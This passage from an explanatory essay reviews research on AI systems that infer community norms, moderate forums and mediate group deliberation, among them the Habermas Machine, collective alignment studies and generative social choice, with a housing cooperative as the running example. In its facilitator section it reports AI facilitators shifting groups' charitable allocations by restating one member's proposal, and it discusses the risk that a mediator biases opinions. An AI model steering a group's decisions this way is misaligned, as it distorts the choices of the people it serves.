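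GPT-5.2's accuracy was 69 per cent on rules about civility and 63 per cent on self-promotion, but only 44 per cent on relevance and 43 per cent on low-effort comments. In the Santa Monica subreddit, a commenter told an opponent that he must work for Dell, and then insulted Dell. The correct answer was the moderators' local rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 identified the insult but chose the general rule about respecting other users. The test allows only one answer per comment, so it probably counts some defensible choices as errors, but the model clearly tends to choose the universal rule.

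Past decisions help more than extra context does. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of free text. In the six largest communities, Jev identified the broken rule in 37.1 per cent of violations when it had only the written rules. Adding the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit raised this to 62.3 per cent. Jev flagged nearly a third of the acceptable comments either way. In the PluRule test, which covers a much wider range of communities, the gain was smaller, from 35.3 to 43.9 per cent. A second model, Laya, improved little with past cases in either setting.

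The gain suggests that much of a rule's meaning lies in how the community has applied it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reached the same conclusion by extracting lists of expressions associated with removal in each subreddit. Communities that seemed to share a norm enforced it quite differently. This supports the argument in Neumann and Turk's *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a written policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what a model does. In *Asking for It* (2026), Samory and Pamfile instead trained small models to pick the applicable rule from a community's list, and the models also worked on communities and rules absent from the training data.

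What a community values may be harder to recognise than what it rejects, which moderators' removals record. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick out the comments that scored in their community's top 5 per cent, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. With plain prompts, models such as GPT-4o missed more than 80 per cent of these comments, including in-jokes, casual humour and accounts of personal experience. Given one highly rated comment and one ordinary one, the best prompted model would rank them correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for models trained separately on each community. Ranking comments by how inoffensive they were did worse than chance.

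Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the exact error rates will become outdated. The gap between how models handle general manners and how they handle local rules appeared in several datasets and is probably the more reliable finding. It also matters more for a mediator, because the cooperative's members don't need help with general manners.

### Asking the members

The alternative is to ask the group's members what their norms are. Most of the research on this method concerns how chatbots should behave towards the public, but an operator could use the same procedures in a building.

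In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose a chatbot's rules using Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements that each main opinion group agreed with, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as a constitution, or list of principles. Roughly half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

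They then trained one model on each constitution by having it criticise and revise its own answers using the principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The public's input therefore changed the model modestly, although the researchers chose how to merge and reword that input between the votes and the training.

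A vote on a slogan reveals little about the reason behind it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to get at the reasons in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their method, moral graph elicitation, runs as follows:

1. A participant sees a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews her about how it should respond, and keeps asking until it can write down what she thinks deserves attention in such a case. The result is a "values card".
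3. Other participants read a story about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person became wiser.
4. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph, and the values that the arrows favour most come out on top for that kind of case.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that collects people's values and combines them into a graph. The paper reports a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph fair even if their own value had not won. The paper left training a model on the graph for later work.

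The method is attractive for small groups because people with relevant experience can have influence without being named as experts. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion, for example, often ranked at the top. Ten night workers might do better with this method than in a ballot if their account of sleeping by day persuaded neighbours who had never thought about it. But much depends on the stories, which a language model writes, and a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look wise.

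OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's existing rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and scored a list of criteria. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

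OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which a model drafted in one version of the process and a researcher drafted in the other. The company adopted some proposals for the next edition of the Model Spec, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the wording with the participants. The model that applied the Model Spec had earlier training on human preferences, so part of the 80 per cent agreement may have come from that training and not from the document.

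A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used what the same participants had written to publish about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, with ratings from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). A shorter version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. In a further study with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three out of four comparisons. *CoVal* presents the criteria as a tool for diagnosing how models differ from what people want.

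The short version can also leave out a view. On the question of whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full set included one criterion that the model take a clear side and another that it give arguments for and against. The two conflict, and the short version kept only the second. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the people they asked.

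Who is asked and how their answers are combined both affect the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Training models on all the ratings, including the disagreements, reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training them on the majority's verdict.

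Having a language model answer as each member would be cheaper than asking the members themselves, but unusual views would be the first to be lost. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) and found that people's preferences vary substantially more than current models' responses do.

These projects asked people what they themselves wanted or thought wise. None set out to measure a social norm, which would require asking what people believe others do and expect. Leaving that out is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of unconnected users, but a housing cooperative needs both kinds of information.

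### When the two answers disagree

Suppose the cooperative's operator tries both procedures before the vote on letting. A sound meter on the stairs records 40 noisy middays in three months, and the operator finds no complaint, sharp remark or refused favour after any of them. Judged by sanctions, the building has no norm against noise at noon. But in a questionnaire, 80 of the 100 members say daytime quiet matters.

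Both could be true for several reasons. Most members are at work at noon and never hear the suitcases. The night workers do hear them, but each may say nothing because they expect no support from the neighbours. The thirty opponents of letting may like quiet but not want to police it. Or members may be imposing sanctions too subtle for the operator to notice, such as a cooler greeting on the stairs.

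Two more questions would narrow this down. Out of ten neighbours, how many do you think keep quiet at noon? And how many would think badly of you if you didn't? Suppose members typically answer four and three. A member who would keep quiet only if at least half the building did so and expected it of her would have no reason to start. On Bicchieri's account, most members would then value daytime quiet, but few would treat it as a norm. If the typical answers were eight and eight, a norm with hidden or burdensome enforcement would be the better guess.

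The mediator can therefore tell a new host that most members want quiet at noon, few expect it of each other and nobody has enforced it. It should not say that "we keep quiet here at noon". If members are wrong about their neighbours, publishing the figure of 80 could help create the norm. That would probably please the night workers, but the members should decide whether to publish it.

Observation can also reveal norms that a questionnaire misses. A week in the courtyard would turn up the rule about Sunday laundry, but a questionnaire about values would be unlikely to, because nobody thinks of the rule as a value.

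For a group of a hundred, asking the members seems the better place to start. It is easy, and the experiments give little reason to trust a model to infer norms from a staircase unaided. Observation is then useful for checking the answers. On a platform with thousands of communities and years of moderators' decisions, it makes sense to rely more on those decisions, provided that people from each community can correct what the system infers.

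### Signs of a wrong answer

An operator may mistake frequency for approval. If most hosts let guests arrive at eleven, noise at eleven is common, but that isn't evidence that anyone accepts it. Votes are better evidence, but they can also reflect things other than approval. Goyal and colleagues treat Reddit scores as a sign of what a community approves of, but a comment may also score well because it was posted early or many people saw it. An inferred norm should raise doubts if the only evidence for it is that people do something, with no case of anyone objecting when somebody didn't.

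A norm may also be out of date. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced the written rules of subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Many settled early on basic civility and rarely departed from it, but subreddits in the most changeable groups switched from one general type of rulebook to another about twice on average. Kachwala and colleagues matched moderators' comments from 2005 to 2023 with rules retrieved in November 2025, and warn that some matches may be anachronistic. In the cooperative, the operator should record when members last enforced each norm. If the last rebuke for Sunday laundry was six years ago, and half the residents have moved in since, the rule may exist only in the mediator's records.

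Finally, an operator may mistake the views of the loudest enforcers for those of the whole group. Even official enforcers disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million actions by moderators of 24 mostly political subreddits and found that about one in seven belonged to a case on which moderators had made opposite decisions. Language models did worst on these disputed cases. The best model scored about 0.51 on them, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 on undisputed cases.

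Bots took 44 per cent of the actions in those logs. In 87 per cent of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One filter against racism deleted a cheerful remark about body fat because the writer had called himself a "europoor". A system that learned norms from the raw log would partly learn the behaviour of older software. Datasets built from public rebukes, by contrast, underrepresent communities whose moderators remove comments without explanation.

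To find out how widely a group holds a norm, the operator should count the people who impose sanctions as well as the sanctions. If three residents of a 100-person building wrote all forty complaints about prams in the hallway, the complaints are weak evidence of a firm norm. The operator should then ask the other 97 residents, including those who own prams, what they think.

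## Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Even when an operator knows what members want and what they expect of each other, somebody still has to write a rule they can adopt. The cooperative's committee could draft a rule on letting, but its three members have their own views, and the other 97 would see only the finished text.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes the problem as a trilemma. A democratic process should give everyone an equal voice, include as many people as possible and get them to think the question through, but it is hard to do all three at once. A ballot of the whole cooperative achieves the first two, though a member can vote without hearing about the cleaners at noon. An online forum is open to all and allows discussion, but members with free evenings will dominate it. A panel drawn by lot can discuss the matter on equal terms, but it leaves out nearly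 everyone. Citizens' assemblies, which work this way, typically have 50 to 200 people, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*.

Trying for all three can take a long time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* recounts how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

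Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is one attempt to get round the trilemma. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions gain their legitimacy from open argument among equals.

### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled the machine on a mediator who visits each party in a separate room. Participants never talk to each other. In the experiments, groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent roughly a quarter of an hour on each:

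1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, judging from what she wrote.
4. A social choice rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one statement. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to obtain several.
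5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system goes through steps 2 to 4 again, this time using the critiques as well, and the participants vote on the results.
7. Each participant says whether she prefers the first winner or the revised one.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to an election with simulated voters. Simulated voters have less power than AI delegates, which would vote in people's place, because the real participants still rank the statements selected in these steps.

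The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. Tessler and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and trained the model to give every statement a score, s, for each participant, so that the scores would account for her choices:

P(she prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(Y) − s(X)))

Suppose a night worker has written that she sleeps until four. The model might give a score of 2 to a draft with quiet hours and 1 to a draft without them, and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that she prefers the draft with quiet hours. The election uses only the order of the scores, so that draft ranks higher on her simulated ballot.

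### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method compares every pair of drafts. If one draft beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities, where each chain is as strong as its weakest majority. One draft then beats another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back.

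In the cooperative's cycle, unrestricted letting beat quiet hours with 65 votes, quiet hours beat a ban with 70, and a ban beat unrestricted letting with 65. Because the two weakest majorities are equal, the Schulze method leaves unrestricted letting and quiet hours tied. If two of the 35 members who put unrestricted letting first switch to the night workers' ranking, with quiet hours first and unrestricted letting last, the majorities become 63, 70 and 67. Unrestricted letting still beats quiet hours directly, with 63 votes, but the chain from quiet hours through a ban to unrestricted letting has a strength of 67, the smaller of its two majorities, so quiet hours win. Nobody can change this result by changing the order of voting, as the chair could when members voted on two options at a time.

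The Schulze method also prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because many of the language model's 16 drafts will be nearly identical. Suppose three people in a group of five favour letting, two favour a ban, and the model writes three nearly identical drafts in favour of letting. If the system counted only first choices, each of those drafts might get one vote and the ban would win with two. Under the Schulze method, all three drafts beat the ban by three to two, so one of them wins. Social choice theorists call this property independence of clones.

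### Three drafts and five members

Suppose the cooperative asks three hosts and two night workers to settle the wording, and they rate three drafts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Draft A lets guests come and go at any hour. Draft B allows letting but keeps guests and cleaners off the stairs from nine to four. Draft C bans letting until the cooperative has soundproofed the stairwell.

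| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Night worker 1 | Night worker 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| Draft C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

All three hosts prefer draft A to B and C, so A beats each of them three to two and wins under the Schulze method. Draft B has the highest total rating and the highest minimum rating. Each host rates B one point lower than A, while each night worker rates it four points higher.

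The operator cannot choose a rule from the members' answers, because the answers are the same under every rule. Counting majorities gives a host's slight preference for A the same weight as a night worker's strong objection. Taking the highest total allows a large loss for a few people to outweigh small gains for many, but it can also sacrifice one person if enough others gain a little. Taking the highest minimum, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, protects whoever likes the result least, but it lets one member block a draft that 99 others love. Picking one of these rules is a moral choice, even if it looks like a technical setting, because the operator decides, before anybody has written an opinion, how much the night workers' sleep should count.

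DeepMind's 2022 predecessor of the machine added up people's predicted ratings, and its designers tried rules ranging from choosing the statement with the highest total to choosing the one with the highest minimum rating. In 2026 they questioned this approach because it assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, the same doubtful assumption behind the totals for the cooperative's three proposals. They also said it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

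The table shows how easily that could happen. If two of the hosts pretend to hate draft B by lowering their ratings from 6 to 1, its total falls from 28 to 18 and A wins with 23. Under the highest-minimum rule, a single host could do the same and reduce B to a three-way tie. Neither lie would affect A's majority over B, because the hosts already rank A above B and a ranking doesn't record how far above. Exaggeration alone therefore gains participants nothing, though they can still misreport the order or write an insincere opinion to mislead the model that predicts their votes.

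The protection has a price, since a ranking hides real intensity along with the fake kind.

A good drafter can make the choice of rule matter less. Suppose the night workers object to draft A, and the machine writes a fourth draft that keeps the quiet hours but lets guests leave their bags in a locker by the gate. If the hosts like this as much as A and the night workers give it a 6, it beats A by two votes to none. It also has a higher total and minimum score than any other draft. This is a reason to judge a mediator partly by the range of drafts it produces. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates among their 16 candidates but added no other mechanism to make them diverse.

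### What the 2023 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly recruited through a website for paid online tasks. They compared it with human mediators in 75 groups, totalling 439 participants. They trained one person in each group of six as a mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still received more support after the researchers allowed for length.

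The machine's advantage over amateurs was modest, and neither side could revise its statement after critiques. A separate set of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In the three main rounds of testing, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the statement revised in response to their critiques over the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because it came later, after they had put in more effort. To test this, the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then rank new statements, some generated using the critiques and some without them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

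The groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40, so the rise equals one person switching in every five groups. In the first round of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

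A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their level of agreement did not change, so reading opposing views was not enough to bring people together. Groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that convergence depends on a good shared statement, whoever writes it. None of the experiments compared the machine with people discussing the question face to face.

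The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They considered nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again, and opinions on some questions moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

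Shifts like these could come from good arguments or from directional bias, where the mediator systematically shifts opinions towards one side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way moved further that way, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against bias but doesn't rule it out, because the check covered only about 120 group discussions and measured only the position each statement took. A statement can take a middle position and still present one side's reasons more attractively.

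### How much the minority counted

The researchers used a model that turns text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". To measure how far the group's statement leaned towards each side, they then worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched its position on that line.

People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the minority's opinions average 0 and the majority's average 1, the typical statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64 as the machine responded to the minority's critiques.

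This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down what most people thought, but weaker evidence that minorities got what they needed. A statement's position on a line does not show whether it kept the reason for an objection. "Letting should be allowed within sensible limits" is a halfway position, but it would not help someone who needs to sleep at noon. Participants also tended to move towards the majority view. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

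### The designers' view in 2026

The machine's underlying language model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, and its prose would be unimpressive by current standards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a retrospective by several of the designers, reports ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it gets. The simulated election, which chose among drafts by applying a counting rule to predicted rankings, contributed the most to the high ratings, more than how well the drafts were written.

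That makes the result depend heavily on the predictions. The designers point out that language models can be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. If the cooperative's night workers are mostly recent immigrants who write short, awkward opinions, the machine could discard drafts they would have liked before they see them. The designers suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, or having the machine ask a question when its prediction is uncertain. Either would be easy in a group of five.

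They also list questions that the experiments left open. Nobody in the study had anything at stake, because the groups' statements changed no law or budget. It remains unknown whether people would write honest opinions if the consequences were real, and whether they would trust the machine after losing.

### Facilitators that join the conversation

More recent research has moved from private mediation to AI facilitators that take part in a live chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. Their decisions affected how $7,200 in real donations was split, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the split. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, each group held one discussion without AI, one with a facilitator that summarised,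 and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, as the typical group reached the maximum score without help. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. In the transcripts, however, people shared turns about as unequally as before and sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

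The facilitators also seem to have changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than they did on their own. Parisi and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the transcripts. When a facilitator repeated one person's unusual proposal in a summary, the proposal became a starting point for everyone else. They had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities to compare, some differences will arise by chance. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could operate even if the model had no political slant. In the cooperative, a facilitator could have the same effect by restating a host's passing suggestion that quiet hours should run from noon to two.

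These results show that participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a mediator improved a decision, and that an agreement score can stay the same while the content of the decision changes. They do not contradict the 2023 experiments, which used harder questions and a system that chose among drafts by election.

The choice of score matters too. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) compared three language models as chat facilitators and rated them by how closely the final proposal resembled the participants' initial opinions in wording and meaning. ChatGPT 4.0 scored highest. But a proposal can resemble what everyone wrote even if nobody would accept it. The measure also penalises ideas that no participant had thought of, such as the locker by the gate.

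### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues did not test their method on groups larger than five, and a group that small hardly needs an AI, since a competent person could read five opinions and draft a statement. The method can answer Fishkin's trilemma only if it works for hundreds or thousands of people. Current language models can take in thousands of opinions at once, but it would be harder for anyone to check whether the resulting statement reflects those opinions or includes some that the model made up.

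The designers propose merging statements in stages, which they call hierarchical aggregation. A town of 1,000 residents would divide into 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then merge the statements from every ten tables as if they were ten people's opinions, and merge the resulting ten statements into one. This would produce 111 statements in all, but each would draw on only ten opinions or statements, so a resident could follow her table's contribution upwards and see where it changed or disappeared. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice.

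Seating would matter a great deal. In the worst case, where every stage follows its majority, a view could win with the support of six people at six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of 1,000 residents. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, but it would also split up small groups. If the cooperative's 100 members sat at ten tables, there would be about one night worker at each, outnumbered nine to one. If the night workers sat together, they would write one of the ten statements that went forward, including their reasons. An operator could run the process both ways to see whether the result changes.

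A system that seeks endorsement from very many people may also produce short statements that say little, the designers warn. Suppose the machine offers the cooperative's five drafters the sentence "All members should be able to enjoy their homes", and everyone gives it a 6. Its total of 30 and lowest rating of 6 both beat draft B's, so the rules that protected the night workers would select it even though it decides nothing. Draft A would still defeat it by three to two under the Schulze method, but only because three people share a favourite. In a large group where every specific proposal has more opponents than supporters, the empty sentence could beat them all.

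One remedy is to require every draft to answer the question, for example by stating the hours when guests may arrive. Another is to publish a slate, a small set of statements chosen together to represent the group, so that no single statement has to please everybody.

### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than bland wording. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine produces agreements in place of deliberation. People who deliberate give each other reasons and answer objections, and they may find that they cannot agree. The machine collects their opinions in private and always returns a statement, so a group cannot end in deadlock. He also objects that it takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, when argument is partly meant to help people work out what they ought to want.

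He adds that the designers have misread Habermas, the philosopher they named the machine after. He says Habermas held that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises similar doubts about a machine that generates consensus, including about what kind of agreement it produces and how it affects people's practical autonomy.

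Parts of this criticism are mistaken. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, citing the 2022 predecessor, which maximised total ratings. The later version counts rankings, and as the three drafts showed, the two methods can choose different winners. The claim that the process leaves preferences untouched is also hard to maintain, because participants' views changed.

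The designers' main reply is that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They add that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they would have preferred another. The machine's statements, they say, are proposals for people to amend or reject, and should not become binding policy by themselves. They concede that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet, though it spares people the social pressure of speaking in front of others.

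This shows that the machine doesn't have to hide disagreement, but a system that selects drafts by predicted approval is unlikely to give a group a frank account of its disagreements. People may well prefer a warm paragraph about shared values to a plain one saying that they are split. Enríquez and colleagues similarly note that user satisfaction in general can favour validation over challenge and simplicity over nuance.

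A mediator discovers a consensus if the members already agreed without realising it, and generates one if they agree only because of what they read and did during the process. The 2023 experiments contain some of each. Participants said their view had not changed in about 60 per cent of discussions, and that they had moved closer to the group in another 30 per cent. In about 67 per cent, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original words did. So in at least a quarter of discussions, participants kept their view and found that the final statement expressed it better than they had.

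Revel and Pénigaud defend systems like this as tools for discovery that can show people common ground they had overlooked. They deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure, so they cannot mean that the system finds an answer that already existed. They compare its output to a compass, which suggests a direction but not an exact location.

Generated agreement is not necessarily worse than agreement that already existed, because deliberation is meant to let people change their minds when they hear a good reason. But it needs more scrutiny, because people can also change their minds because they are tired, the prose is smooth, or everyone else seems to accept the statement. The cooperative could check by asking members, before they see any draft, whether they would accept letting with quiet hours. If 80 say yes, the machine's later statement to that effect describes agreement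 that already existed. If 40 say yes and 80 endorse the statement a week later, the operator should ask the other 40 what changed their minds. An answer such as "I hadn't known that ten people here sleep during the day" would suggest that they had heard a good reason.

The critics are right that endorsement should not be the only measure of success, and that a mediator should not replace discussion where people can talk. The cooperative's members can hold a meeting, so the machine would be more useful for drafting text after they have argued than for replacing the argument. But a town of 100,000 is too large for such a meeting, and its realistic alternative may be an opinion poll, which involves even less reasoning than machine mediation.

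Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes an untested design that responds to several of the objections. Each draft would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system would link every clause to the contributions behind it, and test each link by removing a contribution and regenerating the text to see whether the clause remains. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would take effect until people had approved it. For the cooperative, the system might write that members accept letting outside the hours of nine to four, but still disagree about who should deal with guests who ignore the rule. The text would then at least include the objection of the thirty opponents, who have dreaded that job from the start.

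## Keeping minority views in the result

A one-page summary of a thousand opinions has to leave most of them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured whether summaries leave out minority views, meaning positions that a small part of the group holds, more often than common ones.

The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping and public health insurance. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it, from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well any summary represents any opinion. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

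They identified minority opinions in two ways. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. For all ten questions, they also used a program to pick out opinions whose text was unlike the rest.

Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. When people classified themselves, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the program classified them, the gap averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers split the opinions at random. The researchers had rescaled the ratings, so 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale, and 0.036 is under a third of a point.

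That is a modest loss on average, but a few opinions could still have vanished completely. The measurements are also rough. The trained model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own ratings, though the best general-purpose model's correlation was just 0.20. People can misjudge whether they are in a minority, as the landlords did, and a program that looks for unusual text may pick out unusual wording rather than unusual opinions. But the two methods have different weaknesses and both found a gap in the same direction, so the loss is probably real.

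When the researchers tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, those near the top fared no better than those near the bottom, even though the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. Shuffling the list is therefore unlikely to help.

The loss was much more uneven in a real consultation. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, in which officials used language models and human review to process over 64,600 responses. The study compared two official six-sentence summaries, one on education and one on trust, with 5,253 of the responses behind them. A program scored each response's coverage by how similar its meaning was to that of the closest sentence in the summary. The study counted responses as excluded if they scored more than one standard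 deviation below the average.

By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of responses on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These totals are not very informative, because about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped set of scores falls that far below the average. The differences between groups are more informative. The trust summary excluded 88 per cent of the 193 responses that expressed distrust of technology and its oversight. The education summary excluded 79 per cent of the 173 responses that criticised educational technology and none of the 335 about skills for work. Short responses also scored lower.

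Some criticism remained. Under 1 per cent of the 304 responses sceptical of AI in education counted as excluded, and one sentence of the trust summary reports strong scepticism. A low score can reflect different wording more than a missing idea.

### Where a view can disappear

The night workers' need for sleep could drop out at any of four stages.

| Stage | How the view disappears | How to notice |
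|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The meeting is at noon, when they are asleep | Compare the attendance list with the membership |
| Summarising | "Suitcases wake me at eleven" becomes "some concerns about noise" | Compare the summary with what they wrote |
| Drafting | None of the drafts includes daytime quiet hours | Read the rejected drafts as well as the winner |
| Selection | The counting rule picks a draft that suits the other ninety | Rerun the count under another rule |

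The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportional weight, but no drafting method can include the views of people who never took part.

### A slate with a guarantee

One remedy is to publish a slate of statements instead of just one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) sets out what would make such a slate fair.

Suppose that *n* people want a slate of *k* statements. The system matches each person to one statement, with *n/k* people to each, rounding where necessary. The slate has balanced justified representation if some matching of this kind leaves no group that meets all three of these conditions:

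- The group has at least *n/k* members.
- There is some possible statement that every member would rate at θ or higher, where θ can be any rating.
- Every member rates the statement matched to her below θ.

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members agree on one, at least one of them must be matched to a statement as good as that one.

The procedure puts two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that as many people as necessary would rate as highly as possible. For 100 people and five statements, it runs as follows:

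1. The model writes a statement that makes the 20th-highest rating in the group as high as it can be.
2. The model predicts everyone's rating of that statement. The system matches the 20 people with the highest ratings to it and sets them aside.
3. The system repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

This works if the model answers perfectly. Suppose 20 people would all give some statement at least a 5. When the round that first sets one of them aside begins, all 20 are still present, so the model could write their statement. The statement it does write must therefore have at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The person set aside then has a statement she rates at least a 5, so the group has no complaint under the definition.

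GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-level scale, though it put pairs of ratings in the right order 87 per cent of the time. It was poor at finding 20 people who could agree, so Fish and colleagues used a separate program to group similar people and asked GPT-4o only to write for each group.

In an August 2024 trial, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the system produced five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels, and only one gave a rating below "well".

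This is a good result, but matching people to statements after they have rated them makes any slate look better. When GPT-4o simply wrote five statements in one go from the same answers, 78 people chose one of the top two levels. The full procedure's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for groups with a possible complaint, using each slate's statements as alternatives to the other's. They found a group of at most five people for their own slate and nine for the simpler one.

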